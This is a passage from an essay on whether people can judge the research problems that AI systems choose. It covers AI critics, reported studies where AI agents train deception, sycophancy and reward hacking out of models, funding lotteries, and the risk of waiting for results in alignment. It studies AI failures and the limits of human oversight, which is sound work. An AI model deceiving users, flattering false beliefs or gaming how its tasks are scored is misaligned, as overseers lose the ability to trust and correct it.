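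Experts have a better record at rejecting weak work, at least when judging finished papers. Manuscripts rejected by the leading medical journals generally received fewer citations than those accepted, and ecology journals were much less likely to reject papers that went on to be highly cited. The evidence for proposals is thinner, because researchers rarely see what rejected projects would have achieved. Reviewers also missed flaws that they could have found in the text of AI-written ideas, such as weak comparisons and disguised copying.

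People could reject proposals more reliably if they asked an AI critic to identify specific flaws. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was right 80% of the time rejected four of five misguided proposals but also 19 of 95 sound ones. Suppose an AI critic finds the real flaw in 90% of misguided proposals and raises a mistaken objection to 30% of sound ones. If people accept 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the mistaken objections, they will again reject about four misguided proposals, but only about three sound ones.

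This depends on how many flaws the critic finds. If it shares the blind spots of the system that wrote the proposals and finds the flaw in only 30% of the misguided ones, people will catch only one or two of the five. They may still feel more confident than before, because they will have judged 90% of the critic's objections correctly. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for research proposals.

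An agenda of sound projects can also be bad if it leaves out something more important. Of the three demands on oversight, noticing such a gap is the one with the least evidence on whether people can do it. Grant panels judge the applications they receive, conference reviewers judge the papers submitted to them, and the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues compared proposals for questions that someone else had chosen. None of them had to say what was missing. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited counterfactual reasoning among the main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Overseers need this kind of reasoning to notice a gap, because they have to imagine an agenda that nobody has proposed.

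Human researchers may also neglect important problems. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties because people tend to work on whatever is most tractable. If so, overseers from that community could approve an AI's agenda without noticing that it has the same gap.

Overseers might do better if they wrote their own list of important problems before seeing the AI's. Suppose they list 20 problems, the AI lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent and every problem is equally easy to think of, a method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total number of important problems as

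20 × 30 / 12 = 50.

The two lists contain 38 different problems, so about 12 would be missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because people and models learn from much of the same literature and tend to think of the same problems. The estimate also depends on whether the overseers can tell which of the AI's 30 problems are important.

Researchers could test directly whether overseers notice gaps in a research agenda by adapting a method that Leike recommends for testing AI assistance, in which researchers add a known flaw to an answer and check whether people find it with and without help. They would take an agenda that several expert groups considered complete, remove a project that all of them considered essential, and see how often other experts noticed the omission. This would show whether people can spot gaps in areas they already understand, but not whether they would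 notice the absence of a problem whose importance only the AI had recognised.

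## Can results take the place of judgement about importance?

If people can't reliably tell whether an AI has chosen an important problem, they can choose the problem themselves and score the AI only on solving it. They can also let the AI choose and check its choices against what happens later, or spread their money so that less depends on any one judgement.

### Scoring an AI on a goal that people chose

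In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents at Anthropic ten known language model failures to fix, such as deceiving users or going along with a user's false belief (sycophancy). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature, described its method before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

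The score for each benchmark was the share closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. Their best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

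For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for fixing seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, according to Anthropic. But the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its general abilities, though a second attempt might have fixed this.

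Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own approach, so the agents may not need experienced researchers to guide their choice of methods. But before the agents began, people had decided that deception and sycophancy mattered, chosen benchmarks to measure them, and picked models with room to improve. The study is evidence that the agents have good experimental taste, but almost no evidence of how well they choose problems.

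A fixed goal also leaves out whatever people measured only roughly or didn't think to measure. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score on one of three tests of general ability. Scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each method passed because the test was too small for a single drop of that size to count as significant, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. And if a failure has no benchmark because it is new or rare, the agents have no score to improve, so someone still has to decide which unmeasured failures deserve a benchmark.

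### Famous problems in mathematics

AI systems have had even more striking success with goals that mathematicians set long ago. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the help of internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers.

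These problems were on the list because mathematicians had been writing about them for years. Solving them took extraordinary skill, including in choosing which intermediate results to aim for, but mathematicians already knew without an AI's help that the Riemann hypothesis was important.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. These successes show which of the 4,000 problems were tractable for the model, but not that it could have drawn up the list itself.

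Drawing up such a list takes judgement. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who collected them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each.

AI models have ranked math problems by importance. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), models from four developers compared pairs of problems, and OpenAI's release included results on 90 of the 500. But the criteria include a problem's fame, and the models have read what mathematicians wrote about these problems, so their ranking may largely repeat human opinion. The ranking also covers only problems that someone had already stated.

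Cheap solutions can make it less urgent to choose the right problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a company can try every problem on a list without asking which matters most. It then has to decide which of the resulting papers deserve mathematicians' attention, and it cannot determine that from the proofs.

Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would use them in many ways, some of them practical. Finding out which uses are practical could take years. Researchers also can't try everything in fields where a single experiment takes months or costs millions.

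### Checking choices against later events

When people or AI systems do choose the problem, there are several ways to test the choice without relying on another expert's opinion.

| Check | What it can show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | Whether a project is likely to work | Hours to about two years |
| Scored forecast | Whether a judge can predict specific events | Until the events happen or fail to happen |
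| Replayed decision | How well a model chooses between projects whose outcomes it has not seen | Days, but only for projects with known outcomes |

Even an inaccurate pilot study can save a lot of money. Suppose that one proposal in ten would work, that a pilot costs a tenth as much as the full project, and that it is right 80% of the time. Without pilots, a laboratory pays for ten full projects per success. With pilots, 26 of every 100 proposals pass, and eight of those work. The 100 pilots and 26 projects together cost as much as 36 full projects, or 4.5 per success.

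In AI research, small pilot experiments are a useful but imperfect guide to large ones. The half-hour training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues produced methods that also worked on larger models. But in Anthropic's earlier project on weak supervisors, one of the best methods barely helped when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Pilots also favour problems that show results quickly, and Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. A pilot of any length mainly tests whether a problem is tractable, so a project can pass easily and still not be worth doing.

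People can get closer to forecasting importance by predicting checkable events that would be signs of it. Before starting a project, an AI and its overseers might each record the probability that two other groups will use the method within two years, or that a developer will change a safeguard because of the result. Comparing these forecasts with what happened gives both the AI and the overseers a track record. There seems to be no public record of this kind for AI systems' choices of research problems.

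Collecting enough results to compare a model's judgement with a person's would be slow. Suppose the model picks the better of two projects 75% of the time and the person does so 65% of the time, with independent errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a laboratory would need about 330 pairs of projects with known outcomes. It would also have to fund some projects that both the model and the person expected to fail. Outcomes are also imperfect measures of importance, because other groups may adopt a method only because it is fashionable.

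Researchers can avoid most of the wait for results by testing a model on past decisions. They show it two projects that began after its training data ends, withhold the results, and ask which it would have funded. But recent projects have had little time to prove important. If a model's training data ends in early 2026, less than a year of later outcomes is available by that December, whereas highly novel papers from 2001 overtook conventional ones in citations only in their fourth year. Testing an older model, or training a new one only on old text, would allow a longer follow-up, but good judgement in such a model would be weaker evidence about the systems in use now.

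A replay can also cover only projects that someone carried out. Wang's comparison of ways to choose among rejected ICLR papers recovered outcomes that most studies of funding miss, but those papers also described finished work. If a model picks a problem nobody has tried, there is no outcome to compare.

### Lotteries and mixed portfolios

Funders who doubt their own rankings can rely on them less by using a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest.

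New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced a funding lottery in 2013. It explained in the NZ Herald that highly innovative applications kept missing its funding threshold because reviewers considered them too risky or unconventional. Its Explorer Grants go to potentially transformative ideas that pass an assessment and are then drawn at random. The council's *2026 Explorer Grants* offer NZ$150,000 for up to two years. The money is meant for early work before researchers apply for larger grants, so the scheme also funds pilot studies.

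The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses lotteries more sparingly. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, it tried lotteries between 2018 and 2020 in a scheme for postdoctoral researchers, and since 2021 has allowed all its schemes to use them for proposals very close to the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to decide which proposals are close enough. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty range around it. If that range includes the provisional funding line, the proposal enters the draw.

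The two schemes address different errors. The Swiss lottery mostly deals with noise in individual reviewers' judgements, since another panel might easily have ranked two proposals near the funding line the other way round. New Zealand's lottery is meant to counter a bias against risk that reviewers share, but it can't help a proposal that they wrongly reject in the initial assessment, before the draw.

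There is little evidence yet on whether lotteries lead to better research. Researchers at HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford, used the New Zealand draw as a randomised experiment. They followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years and could not tell whether funding had affected their later output. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Even a clear result would have shown the effect of the funding, but not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that a partial lottery at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation led to a more diverse group of grantees. That may be valuable, but it doesn't measure how important their research was.

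A common objection is that a clearly better proposal can lose to a weaker one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) raises it against schemes that give every proposal above a threshold the same chance. NIH data allow a rough estimate of the cost. Among the best-scoring fifth of grants, scores had a correlation of about 0.09 with citations. If the NIH could afford only half of those grants, funding the better-scoring half instead of drawing lots would raise average citations by

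0.09 × 0.80 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

where 0.80 is how far the better half's average score lies above the group's, in standard deviations. Given the spread in Li and Agha's data, that is roughly 40 citations per grant, or 14% of the average. It would take about 3,000 grants in each group to detect a difference this small, far more than any of these lotteries has funded.

Funders could keep some of this information by giving better proposals better odds. In most current schemes, a slightly higher score can lift a proposal from no chance at all to the same chance as everything else in the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on Swiss grant reviews and on reviews from two machine learning conferences. Changing one review by a single point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3.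 They suggest making the chance rise steadily with the score u:

p = wu + b, but never below 0 or above 1.

The funder chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In one of their examples, four proposals with chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 compete for two awards. A steeper slope moves the result away from a pure lottery and towards an ordinary ranking.

Funders can also combine selection methods. In the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas Programme, reviewers choose twelve projects and the fund draws twelve more at random from the remaining high-quality applications, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*. A laboratory could let an AI choose some projects and people choose others, then draw the rest at random from proposals that passed a basic check. That would limit the damage if the AI or the people had poor judgement. The random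 group would also show what happens to projects that neither would have picked.

A lottery with AI applicants would need limits on entries. An AI that submitted a hundred versions of one idea would have a hundred chances to win, so the laboratory would have to group similar proposals before the draw. This is less of a problem with human applicants, because they need time to write each proposal.

### When it is dangerous to wait for results

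All of these checks assume that people can be wrong for a while without serious harm. Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that this assumption may not hold for alignment research. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but a patient may die if the drug fails. Tests on cells in a dish are safe but may not predict what happens in people. Researchers in many fields face this tradeoff between directness and safety, and Griffin thinks it may be much worse in alignment than in capabilities research.

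A laboratory that wants more capable models can judge an idea by whether benchmark scores or profits eventually rise. Griffin claims that measuring these results is not the dangerous part, but does not claim that the research is safe. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a superhuman system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Alignment researchers therefore depend on indirect evidence, such as human approval, which is risky to train on.

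How far the objection applies depends on what happens when a project fails, as well as on how quickly people would notice.

| Field | Can people wait for the final result? |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes. An unimportant theorem wastes effort but does no harm. |
| Physics | Usually. Bowkis and colleagues give it as an example of a field where testing corrects mistakes well. |
| Psychology | Usually, but errors can last longer because hypotheses are harder to verify. |
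| Medicine | In stages, starting with tests that put few people at risk. |
| Alignment of weak models | Usually. Researchers can measure many failures before anyone relies on the model. |
| Alignment of models that could cause a catastrophe | No. The first clear evidence of a mistake could be the catastrophe. |

The objection is therefore strongest for one part of alignment research, and it may be possible to weaken it even there. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests having AI agents run many experiments to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI research. Researchers have more reason to trust a method on stronger systems if they know it catches planted errors in weaker ones.

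Early results with a stronger model are promising. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 develop alignment training for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit gave useful feedback without exposing the public to the model. But it covered only failures people already knew to look for, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

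The hard part of choosing research problems is deciding in advance which failures to study. Experiments on weaker models can guide that choice if stronger models fail in similar ways. But if a dangerous failure appears only in models capable of causing a catastrophe, a pilot experiment on a weaker model would not detect it, and the problem would look unimportant until it was too late to study safely.
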